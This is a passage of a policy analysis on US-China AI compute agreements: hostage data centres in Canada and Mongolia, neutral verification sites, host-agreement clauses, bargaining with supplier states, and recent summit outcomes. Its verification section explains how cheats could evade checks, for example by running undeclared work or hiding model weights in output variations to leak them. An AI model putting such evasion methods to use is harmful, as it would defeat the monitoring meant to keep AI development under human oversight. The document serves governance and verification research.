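A government might also trigger the destruction because it expected to suffer less than its rival. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, prompted an exchange with Kokotajlo in which its author raised this possibility. If China's economy depended less on AI chips, Beijing could wipe out both sides' compute and come out ahead. American leaders would foresee this and refuse the deal. The cold-storage figures suggest that China could also have reason to suspect the United States, which would hold ten times as much of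 the surviving compute.

The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin is more positive. In comments reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says the scheme, if it works, would let a handful of powers trigger a "global compute winter" but would not let them cut off their enemies while sparing themselves. He considers this a big improvement on an off switch whose owner is immune. The advantage lasts only as long as the two sides have similar amounts to lose.

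False alarms are a bigger problem with AI experiments than with missiles. According to the LessWrong post, radar can show whether a country has launched its missiles, and each side knows that the other can see this. A dangerous AI experiment would give no such signal, so governments would depend on experts who disagree about which experiments are dangerous.

In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The LessWrong author objected that Plan A describes the means of destruction in detail but has no procedure for settling such disputes. Kokotajlo answered that his group had debated how much structure to impose and would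 gladly accept a better system. He said even the loose version would be better than the present situation.

A reversible off switch would be an improvement. Chips that stop when the messages stop could in principle start again when the messages resume. At the Carnegie paper's revenue rates, 10 gigawatts of data centres with new chips would earn about $20 billion a month, so a week's mistaken shutdown would cost each side nearly $5 billion instead of $300 billion. Leaders could then act on a weaker suspicion and apologise if they were wrong. But the lower cost would also tempt governments to use the switch in a trade dispute, which Kokotajlo wants to prevent. The treaty could deal with this by limiting how long and how often a government may pause the other's chips.

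### Hosts as geography

Friedman's last objection is that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as "strategically convenient geography" when they are sovereign states with their own interests. Alexander lends this some support in Astral Codex Ten, where he writes that other countries would receive benefits, including data centres on their territory, but calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary.

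Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, was more dismissive of the Mongolian and Canadian sites and asked whether the rest of the world would just watch peacefully. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* called most of that passage name-calling and explained again why China would want a deal, but did not defend the choice of hosts.

Kokotajlo said in the interview that if Canada refused, the two powers could choose another country. He expects many to want the role because it would give them geopolitical power. Mongolia, which might otherwise get nothing from AI, could ask to see what happens inside the data centres, or to own some of them, in exchange for hosting them.

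Fewer countries could host the American sites than he implies. A host has to be within easy reach of China but not under Chinese control, and it needs a great deal of electricity. The few countries that meet all of these conditions would have a stronger bargaining position as a result.

### What Canada would risk and could demand

Canada has the land, the cold climate and roughly 150 gigawatts of generating capacity, so 10 gigawatts of Chinese data centres would be a large but conceivable addition. If Canada earned $20 million a month from power sales, taxes and fees for every 100 megawatts, it would receive about $24 billion a year, or around 1 percent of its economy. It could do without that income, so it could afford to refuse.

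Voters in the host country might object. Zvi quotes the entrepreneur Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadians letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, especially if the reason was that Canada is a "soft target" for the United States. Zvi doesn't think getting public consent would be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work out, because peace agreements often contain concessions that looked impossible beforehand.

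Canada has been caught between the United States and China before. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, at the request of the United States. China detained two Canadians days later and held them for almost three years. If Chinese data centres stood in Canada and the agreement collapsed, Canada would probably have to choose between helping the United States destroy them and trying to stop it.

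The clause that lets the United States take over sites by force would be the hardest for Canada to accept. President Trump spent much of 2025 saying that Canada should become the 51st American state, and a treaty giving American troops the right to enter at short notice would look to many Canadians like a step towards annexation. But without that right, an American raid on a site would be an attack by one NATO member on another.

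Canada could demand that only its own forces enter the sites, so the United States would have only the remote switch and would have to trust Canada to act within hours. China might like this arrangement even less, because Canada is an ally of the United States and shares intelligence with it. Chinese companies would also have to accept the jurisdiction of Canadian courts, which have ordered OVHcloud to hand over data stored in Europe.

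Canada would also want American consent in writing. In January 2026 Trump threatened it with 100 percent tariffs if it made a trade deal with China, and under the November 2026 export rule, any data centre serving Chinese companies on this scale needs an American licence. Canada could reasonably ask for a permanent exemption from such tariffs and the licence requirement, some of the computing power for its own use, and a promise from both governments to pay for the clean-up if the sites were destroyed.

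### What Mongolia would risk and could demand

The same $24 billion a year would roughly equal Mongolia's 2024 GDP. Mongolia, with 3.5 million people, could become rich from hosting and then lose half its income in a day because of a quarrel between two other governments.

Mongolia couldn't host the sites without help. Its power plants can generate less than 2 gigawatts, under a fifth of the 10 gigawatts the data centres would need, and it already imports electricity from Russia and China. The United States would have to pay for a new power system several times larger than the existing one. If the data centres were destroyed, Mongolia would be left with power stations it had no use for, unless China wanted to buy the electricity.

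Mongolia's location makes the American sites almost perfect hostages. It borders only China and Russia, so every fibre-optic cable, spare part and aircraft has to cross one of those countries. The United States couldn't easily reinforce the sites or remove its chips in a crisis. China could also slow the sites down without using the remote switch or openly breaking the agreement, for instance by inspecting every truck at the border.

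China has used economic pressure on Mongolia before. When the Dalai Lama visited in November 2016, China postponed loan talks and put new fees on Mongolian goods crossing the border. Within weeks, the Mongolian foreign minister said the government would not let him come again. Around 90 percent of Mongolia's exports go to China, so its government would find it very hard to refuse a Chinese request about the data centres.

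Mongolia tries to reduce this dependence through its "third neighbour" policy of building ties with the United States, Japan, Europe and others. Large American investments would support that policy. But under a 1994 treaty, Mongolia and China each promised not to let another country use its territory to harm the other's security. If Beijing decided that an American site in Mongolia was doing dangerous research, it could say that hosting the site broke this promise.

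Any attack would put Mongolians in danger, since many of the guards and technicians would be local. Mongolia could ask that the sites be far from its towns, that nobody use them for military work, and that China rely on the remote switch and give warning before sending in troops. It has a precedent for seeking such assurances. In 2012 the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China, signed a declaration respecting its status as a state free of nuclear weapons.

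Money paid in advance would be worth more to Mongolia than a promise of compensation. After a collapse, the United States and China would be in open conflict, and each would blame the other for the damage. A fund in Mongolia's own name, fully paid into before the first chips arrived, would not depend on either of them admitting fault.

Russia would be the hardest problem, because it would not be a party to the treaty between the United States and China. It supplies most of Mongolia's fuel and some of its electricity, so it could disrupt the American sites there at any time. Kokotajlo says that North Korea should probably not be able to destroy the world's compute. If the two powers put American data centres in Mongolia, they would give Russia a good part of that ability without asking for anything in return.

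## Could a neutral country host a data centre that rivals both trust?

A neutral country could probably host a small data centre where the United States and China check samples of each other's AI work, although nobody has built one. It might need only about a thousand chips, so neither side would lose much computing power if it closed. The main difficulty is that neither government can be sure what the chips really do.

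The idea comes from research on how governments could verify an AI agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the site a "neutral mutually verified data center". A third country or an international body would run it, and both sides would inspect it and control what goes in and out. Each side could keep its ordinary data centres at home, whereas Plan A would put data centres in Mongolia and Canada as hostages.

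### How a check would work

China could check an American company's data centre in the following steps, which combine the scheme of Harack and colleagues with a monitoring device that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have designed but not yet built (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

1. Inspectors from both countries confirm what hardware is in the data centre and that every link to the outside passes through monitoring devices.
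2. The devices compute hashes of the data that crosses the boundary. A hash is a short string that changes if the data changes, and nobody can work backwards from it to the data. China receives the hashes and the company keeps the data.
3. China later picks some hashes at random. The company must send the matching data to the neutral site, along with whatever the site needs to repeat the work.
4. The site confirms that the data produces the same hashes. It then re-runs the work and compares the results.
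5. The site tests whether the work followed the agreed rules. China can keep the content of its tests secret, so that the company can't train a model just to pass them.
6. Both governments learn the result, and the site deletes the data.

China needs only a small sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and China picks *k* records at random, its chance of catching at least one false record is:

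1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. The neutral data centre can therefore be small. Re-running a thousandth of the work of a million chips takes about a thousand similar chips, which would draw roughly 1.3 megawatts if they were H100s.

Keeping the records is also affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a company with 100,000 chips would spend at most about €22.5 million on hard drives to store a year's data, less than 1 percent of the cost of a data centre that size.

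### What a check would prove

A successful re-run shows that the declared model produced the declared output, but it can't reveal an undeclared data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for hidden sites as a separate task, for which governments would need intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this search to be the first task to become impossible as dangerous AI needs fewer chips. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts.

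Operators could also run undeclared work inside a known data centre. Inspectors could try to rule this out by adding up the declared work and showing that too little chip time is left for a violation. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 13,000 H100s at full speed, so inspectors at a site with 100,000 would have to account for 87 percent of its chip time to rule one out. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only 130 chips, so they would have to account for 99.87 percent. Because chips in commercial data centres are often idle, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would be hard to enforce by accounting alone, and a limit of 10²⁴ almost impossible.

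The monitoring devices help because a secret model is of little use if its owner can't get it out of the building. But AI outputs vary slightly when a computer repeats the same work, and a cheat could hide data in those variations. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the outputs exactly repeatable would remove most of the room for hiding data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does this for a model's answers, but training is harder to repeat exactly because each step depends on all the steps before it.

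Harack and colleagues also warn that their scheme can't by itself verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet. This is a serious limitation because AI agents now use such tools routinely.

Some mismatches would be accidental. At the failure rate Meta reported when it trained Llama 3, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. A cheat could blame a missing record on one of these failures, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on how many failures to accept.

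### Why the chips are the hardest part

An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine them all without destroying the chip. Even if China took dozens of chips apart and found nothing wrong, it couldn't prove that the rest were identical. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available safeguards, from design to production, and finds that none gives enough protection on its own.

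A tampered chip at the neutral site could leak the data it processes or report a false result. Confidential computing partly addresses this, but its security depends on the chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it is better suited to checks on a single chip than to whole training runs. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks existing versions are probably good enough for commercial models, but says it might be foolhardy to rely on them against a determined attack by the United States or China.

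A more promising approach is to treat the chips as hostile and to control everything they connect to. Cankaya and colleagues split the light in each optical fibre, so that both sides see the same signal and can check each other's devices. Where the equipment needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the system combines the two. Neither government has to trust a processor the other supplied. Simple monitoring equipment can also use older kinds of chip, which the two countries could inspect more easily or make together.

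This approach works better against leaks than against false results. Exact re-runs normally need the same type of chip as the original work, so the United States would have to rely on Huawei chips to detect Chinese cheating, and China on Nvidia chips to detect American cheating. The site could hide the declared answer from the chips so that they couldn't copy it. Alternatively, it could use software that imitates the chips on another machine, though this would probably be much slower.

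In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral site could start immediately, but know of no public solution to its security problems.

### Monitoring at home or moving the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would not need a neutral host. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would leave large data centres where they are and at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Owners could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The treaty would ban training runs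 above 10²⁴ operations, a total that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach at full speed.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this kind of monitoring is technically sufficient, because inspectors can have a whole site switched off if they are in doubt. But they leave sovereignty aside. A government that wanted to break the treaty could expel the inspectors and switch its chips back on.

Other researchers propose moving the most advanced work to international sites. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could gradually move more of their chips to neutral sites, matching each other's transfers. The work could then be verified in the same building where it is done, and a government that quit would leave some of its chips behind.

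| | Small verification site | Monitoring at home | International sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where most advanced chips are | Owners' data centres | Owners' data centres | A few host states |
| What a government keeps if it quits | All the chips on its soil | All the chips on its soil | Only the chips still at home |
| What a host state could interrupt | The checks | Nothing, as there is no host | Much of the world's advanced AI work |

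Governments could combine these arrangements. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, including MIRI's, include re-runs. International sites would most discourage countries from quitting, but they would also give their hosts far more bargaining power and leave far more for an enemy to bomb. Harack and colleagues expect the host of a site that only does verification to gain little diplomatic or military power, especially if several countries have one.

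### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already keeps a sensitive asset in a third country. Its bank in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the material for ordinary reactor fuel. Member states can draw on it if their normal supply fails. The full stock could run a large reactor for about three years.

Kazakhstan volunteered in 2011 after the IAEA asked for offers. It is the world's largest uranium producer, and the Ulba plant in Oskemen had handled nuclear material for more than 60 years. According to the IAEA, Kazakhstan had also accepted the agency's stricter inspection rules, known as the Additional Protocol.

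The host-state agreement lets the IAEA own and control the bank while Kazakhstan operates it. Kazakh law governs safety and security, but the site must also meet the agency's standards and accept its inspections. A technical agreement and a contract with the Ulba plant complete the legal framework. States that accept the IAEA's general agreement on privileges and immunities may not search or confiscate the agency's property.

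The project took nine years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2010 | The IAEA's board authorises the bank |
| 2011 | Kazakhstan offers to host it |
| June 2015 | The board approves the host agreement, and Russia signs a transit deal |
| August 2015 | Kazakhstan and the IAEA sign the host agreement |
| August 2017 | The storage building opens |
| October to December 2019 | The uranium arrives in two shipments |

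The host of the IAEA's uranium bank was acceptable to all the major powers, but the bank still depended on two of them, Russia and China. The IAEA needed transit agreements with both countries to move uranium to and from the site. It also signed separate contracts with a Kazakh and a Russian transport company (AKIpress, 2019). Some of the uranium had been through a Russian enrichment plant, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*.

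A data centre would need a faster process, because its owner would normally replace the chips twice in nine years. It would also need stronger protection from the host. Kazakh safety officials can examine a uranium cylinder without learning any secrets, but an official with the same freedom in a server room could plant a listening device. On the other hand, the uranium bank cost $150 million to set up and run for ten years, according to NS Energy, and donors including the United States, the EU and the UAE paid for it. A thousand-chip site might cost a similar amount, which the two powers could easily afford.

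### What a host agreement would have to say

A compute agreement could borrow the uranium bank's division between owner and operator, and the legal immunity of a digital embassy. It would need at least these clauses:

| Subject | Possible clause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The host's police and courts may not enter the site or demand its data | Police could be inside before a tribunal rules |
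| Inspectors' access | Both sides' inspectors get long-term visas and may enter at any hour | The host could delay them at the border |
| Power supply | The site has its own generators and a month's fuel, and the host may not block deliveries | A long blockade would still stop the work |
| Defence | The host guards the site, and the United States and China promise not to attack it | Other countries have made no such promise |
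| Seizure | If anyone enters by force, either government may erase all the machines | A government could use a false alarm to stop a check |
| Liability | The host pays for harm its officials cause, and a fund from the two powers covers the rest | Nobody may be able to prove who leaked the data |
| Withdrawal | The host gives two years' notice, and a departing power must complete any open checks | Nobody can force a great power to hand over its data |

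Good design can provide much of the protection that the power and seizure clauses are meant to give. A 1.3-megawatt site could run for a month on about 250,000 litres of diesel, which would fit in a few large tanks. A gigawatt campus would need hundreds of times as much. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to erase or destroy the machines without the other's consent. If one side erased or destroyed them to avoid failing a check, the other would still have the hashes and could demand a repeat at a second site. The neutral site would hold only copies, so losing it would delay verification but destroy no evidence.

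The liability clause is much harder to enforce. If a stolen American model appeared in China, the thief might have copied it at the neutral site or at the company's own data centre, and each government would blame the other. The loss could also be far larger than any fund the two powers would agree to.

Withdrawal is the hardest problem. If the United States or China refused to send its data, neither the host nor an international court could force it to. The treaty could treat refusal as a violation, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can draw a similar conclusion when a state won't cooperate. The other side would then know that something was wrong, but would still have to decide how to respond.

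### Who could pass as neutral?

No host could offer neutral hardware, because the most advanced chips are American designs made in Taiwan. A site with a thousand H100s would also exceed the threshold in the American rule on supplying computing power to Chinese companies, so the American government might have to exempt it.

Power equipment could also be a security risk, since China is a major exporter of transformers and batteries. Harack and colleagues point out that detailed measurements of a chip's power use can reveal the data it is processing. The site could buy its power equipment from a third country and let both sides take apart randomly chosen pieces to inspect them.

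Cables matter less for a small site, which could work without any outside connection. Couriers could bring the data on encrypted drives and deliver the keys separately. The two governments would then need another way to learn the results. Harack and colleagues suggest that human inspectors could use flags visible to observers far outside the site.

Kazakhstan shows that a host doesn't have to be strictly neutral. It belongs to a military alliance led by Russia, yet the United States helped pay for the uranium bank there. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* reports that representatives of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States attended the signing. But Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China, which might worry Washington more if the site held American AI models rather than uranium.

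Switzerland is outside NATO and the EU and hosts many international organisations, but China may distrust it because it adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia in 2022. Singapore has the technical skills and trades heavily with both the US and China, but it signed the San Francisco Declaration. The UAE also signed it, relies on American protection, and has already lost data centres to Iranian drones. Brazil and Indonesia belong to neither American nor Chinese alliances, but the US government lists both as places where chips may be diverted to China.

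Switzerland looks like the best single choice for a small site, because neither power could easily coerce it and it needs little from the project. If China objected, the two governments could use two sites, perhaps in Switzerland and Kazakhstan, and accept a result only if both sites produced it. That would make it harder for either host to falsify a check, but would also give spies two places to steal the data.

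## What would bring host and supplier states into an agreement?

Host and supplier states would join an agreement on compute if they expected to do at least as well inside it as outside. Most hosts could probably ask for little more than their costs, because the United States and China could turn to another country, but a supplier that nobody can replace could demand a large share of what the agreement is worth. Neither power has had to make offers to hosts or suppliers yet, because their AI talks in 2026 covered accidents and military decisions, not compute.

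### Would everyone simply sign?

The AI Futures Project expects worldwide participation in Plan A, its proposed slowdown led by the United States and China, to be "surprisingly easy". Friedman quotes this phrase to dispute it. The reasoning, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The two powers would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly argues that a verification system based on compute would need the consent of relatively few players.

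According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the podcast interview with Kokotajlo, the deal would eventually expand to include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each would regulate its own companies. Astral Codex Ten calls these countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and some of the wealth it creates. A Plan A passage reproduced in *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also promises money, jobs and "a share in the new AI economy" to countries that host the two powers' data centres.

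Friedman replies that these countries are central to the problem. He expects them to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and industrial profits, and says Plan A assumes these conflicts away. *AI 2040*, the LessWrong critique of Plan A, gives small states another reason to hesitate. Agreements normally limit how far powerful states can impose their will, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure is meant to do. Plan A has no such procedure, so an observer with half a vote would have little protection.

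The concentration of the supply chain could help or hinder an agreement. If only one company makes a vital machine, inspectors have only one company to visit, but that company's home government may be able to block the whole agreement.

### The price of joining

Economists call the minimum condition for a deal the participation constraint. A party joins only if it does at least as well inside as outside:

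payments and other benefits − cost of joining ≥ what it gets by refusing

The consequences of refusing to join depend on how the other states respond. If the deal collapses, nothing changes. If it goes ahead without the country, the country might profit by renting unrestricted compute to developers who can't get it elsewhere, or it might suffer because the two powers stop selling it chips. The "client states" argument depends on the assumption that refusing would hurt so much that the powers would have to offer countries very little to join.

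The holdout problem arises when a deal needs the consent of several parties. If a builder needs every house on a street, the last owner to sell may demand most of the profit. Unlike hold-up, this can happen before anyone has sunk money into the project.

Suppose an agreement is worth $50 billion a year to each of two great powers. The agreement needs one irreplaceable supplier and one host, and any of three countries could host equally well. Joining would cost the supplier $6 billion a year in lost sales, and hosting would cost the chosen country $4 billion a year in risk and disruption.

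The hosts have to compete. If one asks for $10 billion, another will accept $9 billion, and the bidding stops at about $4 billion, when hosting barely pays. Nobody can underbid the supplier. After these costs, the agreement creates a gain of:

50 + 50 − 6 − 4 = $90 billion a year

If the irreplaceable parties split this equally, the supplier and the two powers each gain $30 billion. The powers pay the supplier $36 billion and the host $4 billion. The other rows in the table change one assumption at a time.

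| Situation | Gain of each great power | Supplier's gain | Gain of each host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three hosts will do | $30 billion | $30 billion | None |
| The hosts bargain together and share the proceeds | $22.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| The agreement needs all three hosts | $13.7 billion | $13.7 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Any one host will do, but refusing would cost the supplier $20 billion | $36.7 billion | $16.7 billion | None |

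Needing all three hosts costs the two powers together about $33 billion a year, of which only $8 billion pays for the extra hosting. The rest goes to the hosts, which can hold out for more money because the powers need every one of them. The powers should therefore keep a spare host available, even if they never use it.

In the last row, the powers' threat to do $20 billion of harm cuts the supplier's gain nearly in half, and a threat to do $45 billion would remove it. But the example assumes that the powers would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. Crippling TSMC would deprive American companies of their chips, so Taiwan could reasonably doubt that Washington would do it. Washington could more easily threaten tariffs or delay arms sales. The supplier's real gain is probably well above zero but below the full $30 billion.

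### Who is really irreplaceable?

ASML and TSMC come closest to having a veto. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI*, a commentary on a draft treaty to halt superintelligence, says that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. South Korea's memory makers would also be very hard to replace. Each additional supplier with a veto leaves less for everyone else.

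A supplier's best threat depends on what the agreement is for. Plan A lets compute keep growing, so a supplier could hurt both powers by withholding its products. Under a treaty that capped compute, withholding chips would only help enforce the cap. The supplier would instead have to threaten to sell to countries outside the treaty or to keep its sales records secret.

Hosts are rarely as interchangeable as in the example. Dozens of countries could run a one-megawatt site for checking AI work, but few could match Mongolia as a site for American data centres within China's reach. So a host's bargaining power depends a good deal on which scheme the powers choose.

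Countries other than the two powers may also have alternatives to joining an agreement. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that capable countries could pool their compute and build competitive models, though they would probably have to invest much more to keep up. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, because it includes people who left long ago and may not want to return.

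A less ambitious country can use Chinese open models, which it can modify and run on its own servers. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes them as an attractive alternative to an American contract for governments worried about sovereignty. Plan A would gradually take this option away because it recommends against releasing the weights of the most advanced models. Countries that rely on free Chinese models would want guaranteed access to something as good.

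### What each party could be offered

The offers in the table are inferences from what each party has asked for or resisted so far.

| Party | What it could refuse | What it would want | What the powers could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Chip counts and access to packaging plants | Orders for TSMC and no American concessions on its status | Minimum purchases and a separate American pledge |
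| South Korea | Memory sales records | Secure permission to run its factories in China | Permits lasting many years |
| Japan | Export licences and sales records for materials and machines | Customers for its AI exports and safety from Chinese trade pressure | An export quota and a steady supply of rare earths |
| Netherlands | Licences and service records for ASML's machines | Control over its own export decisions | A vote on the list of restricted machines |
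| European Union | Access to civilian data centres | More compute of its own | A guaranteed share under any cap and a role in inspections |
| Cloud companies | Customer records and quick compliance | Predictable rules and a choice of sites | Limits on new sites only, and compensation |
| Host states | Land, power and entry for inspectors | Income, compute and protection | Money in advance and promises from both powers not to attack |

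Washington's cheapest offer would be to give South Korean companies ten-year permits instead of one-year permits, which would require no spending. Seoul would value the offer because Washington would lose some of its leverage over those companies.

Shares of compute are harder to hand out. Under a cap, every gigawatt promised to Europe must come from somebody else's share. Exemptions can also defeat the purpose of an agreement if too many countries get them.

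Taiwan would be the most difficult case. China wouldn't sign a treaty that protected Taiwan's status, so any pledge would have to come from the United States alone. China might then demand something in return for tolerating it. If the pledge were secret, Taiwan would have trouble relying on it after a change of US president.

### What earlier agreements bought

The Treaty of Almelo offered its members shared technology and a veto. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing centrifuges to enrich uranium, which can be used in reactors or, if enriched much further, in bombs. In 1970 they agreed to pool the work. Their company, Urenco, still belongs in equal thirds to the British state, the Dutch state and German utilities, and a committee of the three governments must unanimously approve sensitive exports.

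Many Europeans feared that West Germany would build a nuclear bomb, so it put its first Urenco centrifuges at Almelo, in the Netherlands. A plant in Germany opened only in 1985. Countries have rarely put sensitive equipment abroad partly to reassure others, as West Germany did, although it was already allied with its Urenco partners, Britain and the Netherlands.

In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The veto caused friction in 1978, when Dutch demands for tighter safeguards held up a sale of fuel to Brazil. France later received Urenco's technology on stricter terms, running the centrifuges as sealed "black boxes" at a plant there. The owner of an AI model could offer a host similar terms, letting it use the model without seeing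 the weights.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offered something to nearly every country. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, its members promised to help them use it, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. About 190 states have joined. Some gained by waiting. Japan ratified only in 1976, after securing inspection terms similar to Euratom's.

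But the treaty never specified how much technology members would get. In 1974 India, which hadn't joined, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by tightening their rules for everyone, and many members felt cheated. In 2008 the exporters exempted India, which still hadn't joined, from some of these rules. That weakened the reason for joining, because an outsider now got much of what members had given up weapons to obtain.

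Security promises have a mixed record too. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 and gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A host that put its safety at risk for an AI agreement would have good reason to ask for more than a written promise.

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the closest model for a group of supplier states. From 1949 the United States, its NATO allies and later Japan used it to agree on a list of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty, and each member could veto a change to the list. American aid and technology made membership worthwhile, and a 1951 American law threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the bloc. In the 1980s Washington also offered neutral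 countries such as Switzerland easier licences if they adopted comparable controls.

COCOM's members enforced the rules themselves, with uneven results. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian state company sold the Soviet Union equipment that could help make quieter submarine propellers. Congress later barred the subsidiary from the American market for three years. COCOM closed in 1994 because its members' common enemy had gone. COCOM shows that suppliers will accept losses to hold back a rival, but a compute agreement would require them to accept losses as part of a bargain with a rival.

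### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House announced both steps after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. China's State Council described the same two steps, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

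The channel was still vague two months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

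Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope is unclear, because he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to major operations. The new understanding appears broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

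Neither compute limits nor third countries appear in these accounts of the two summits. That week, data centres abroad came up only in the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which Washington had issued on its own three days before the leaders met. Bessent told CNBC after the trip that "the remote access has been curtailed". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

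A hotline is easy to agree on because it needs only two governments and a small commitment from each. Friedman recommends starting with steps like this. His list also includes limited access to declared civilian data centres, joint tests for specific catastrophic capabilities, and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. He would add withdrawal periods and outside help with disputes.

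Most of this could go ahead without a host or supplier state, except relief from export controls. If the United States wanted to reward China with access to chipmaking machines, the Netherlands and Japan now have export controls of their own and would have to relax them too. Both would probably welcome the sales, but Japan might worry about strengthening China.

### A coalition without China

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a different kind of agreement, in which democracies would cooperate to stay ahead of China. They want a network with no formal organisation, whose members would not have to agree on every AI policy. Members would speed up approval of each other's investments, work together on safety research and adopt common rules for reporting incidents.

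Such a coalition easily meets the participation constraint, because it mostly offers its members more of what they already want. They would get data centres, tax revenue and a say in how companies develop AI. The United States would get power and sites it lacks at home, and might reduce local opposition by spreading construction across several countries.

The United States would need partners to surpass China in electricity generation. China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States and 1,900 in India. The United States and India together generated only about two-thirds as much as China, so the coalition would need Europe, Japan and other allies to surpass it. The Gulf states could not fill the gap, since they generated only about 800 terawatt-hours.

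Phillips-Robins and colleagues admit that allies understandably worry about American reliability, and that Washington has said little about how it would build such a coalition. Allies also have other potential partners. France and the UAE are pursuing a data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for middle powers to work together.

Pax Silica, which the Carnegie paper calls a good first step, already extends beyond democracies. The National's June 2026 list of members includes the UAE, Qatar and Kazakhstan. It also includes many of the countries that might host a neutral site or supply equipment for one, though not Canada or Mongolia. China would therefore have trouble finding a host with no ties to the American group.

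A stronger coalition could make a deal with China easier or harder. The AI Futures Project expects Beijing to want an agreement because it is behind, and a wider gap would give it more reason to sign. But Washington would then have less reason to offer anything. Friedman points out that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Americans are least likely to accept.

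The coalition's members would also have more to lose from a later deal. If Finland or India had built gigawatts of data centres to help democracies stay ahead, a cap negotiated with Beijing could leave many of the centres idle. Those countries would expect compensation, and by then they would control enough compute to hold out for it.
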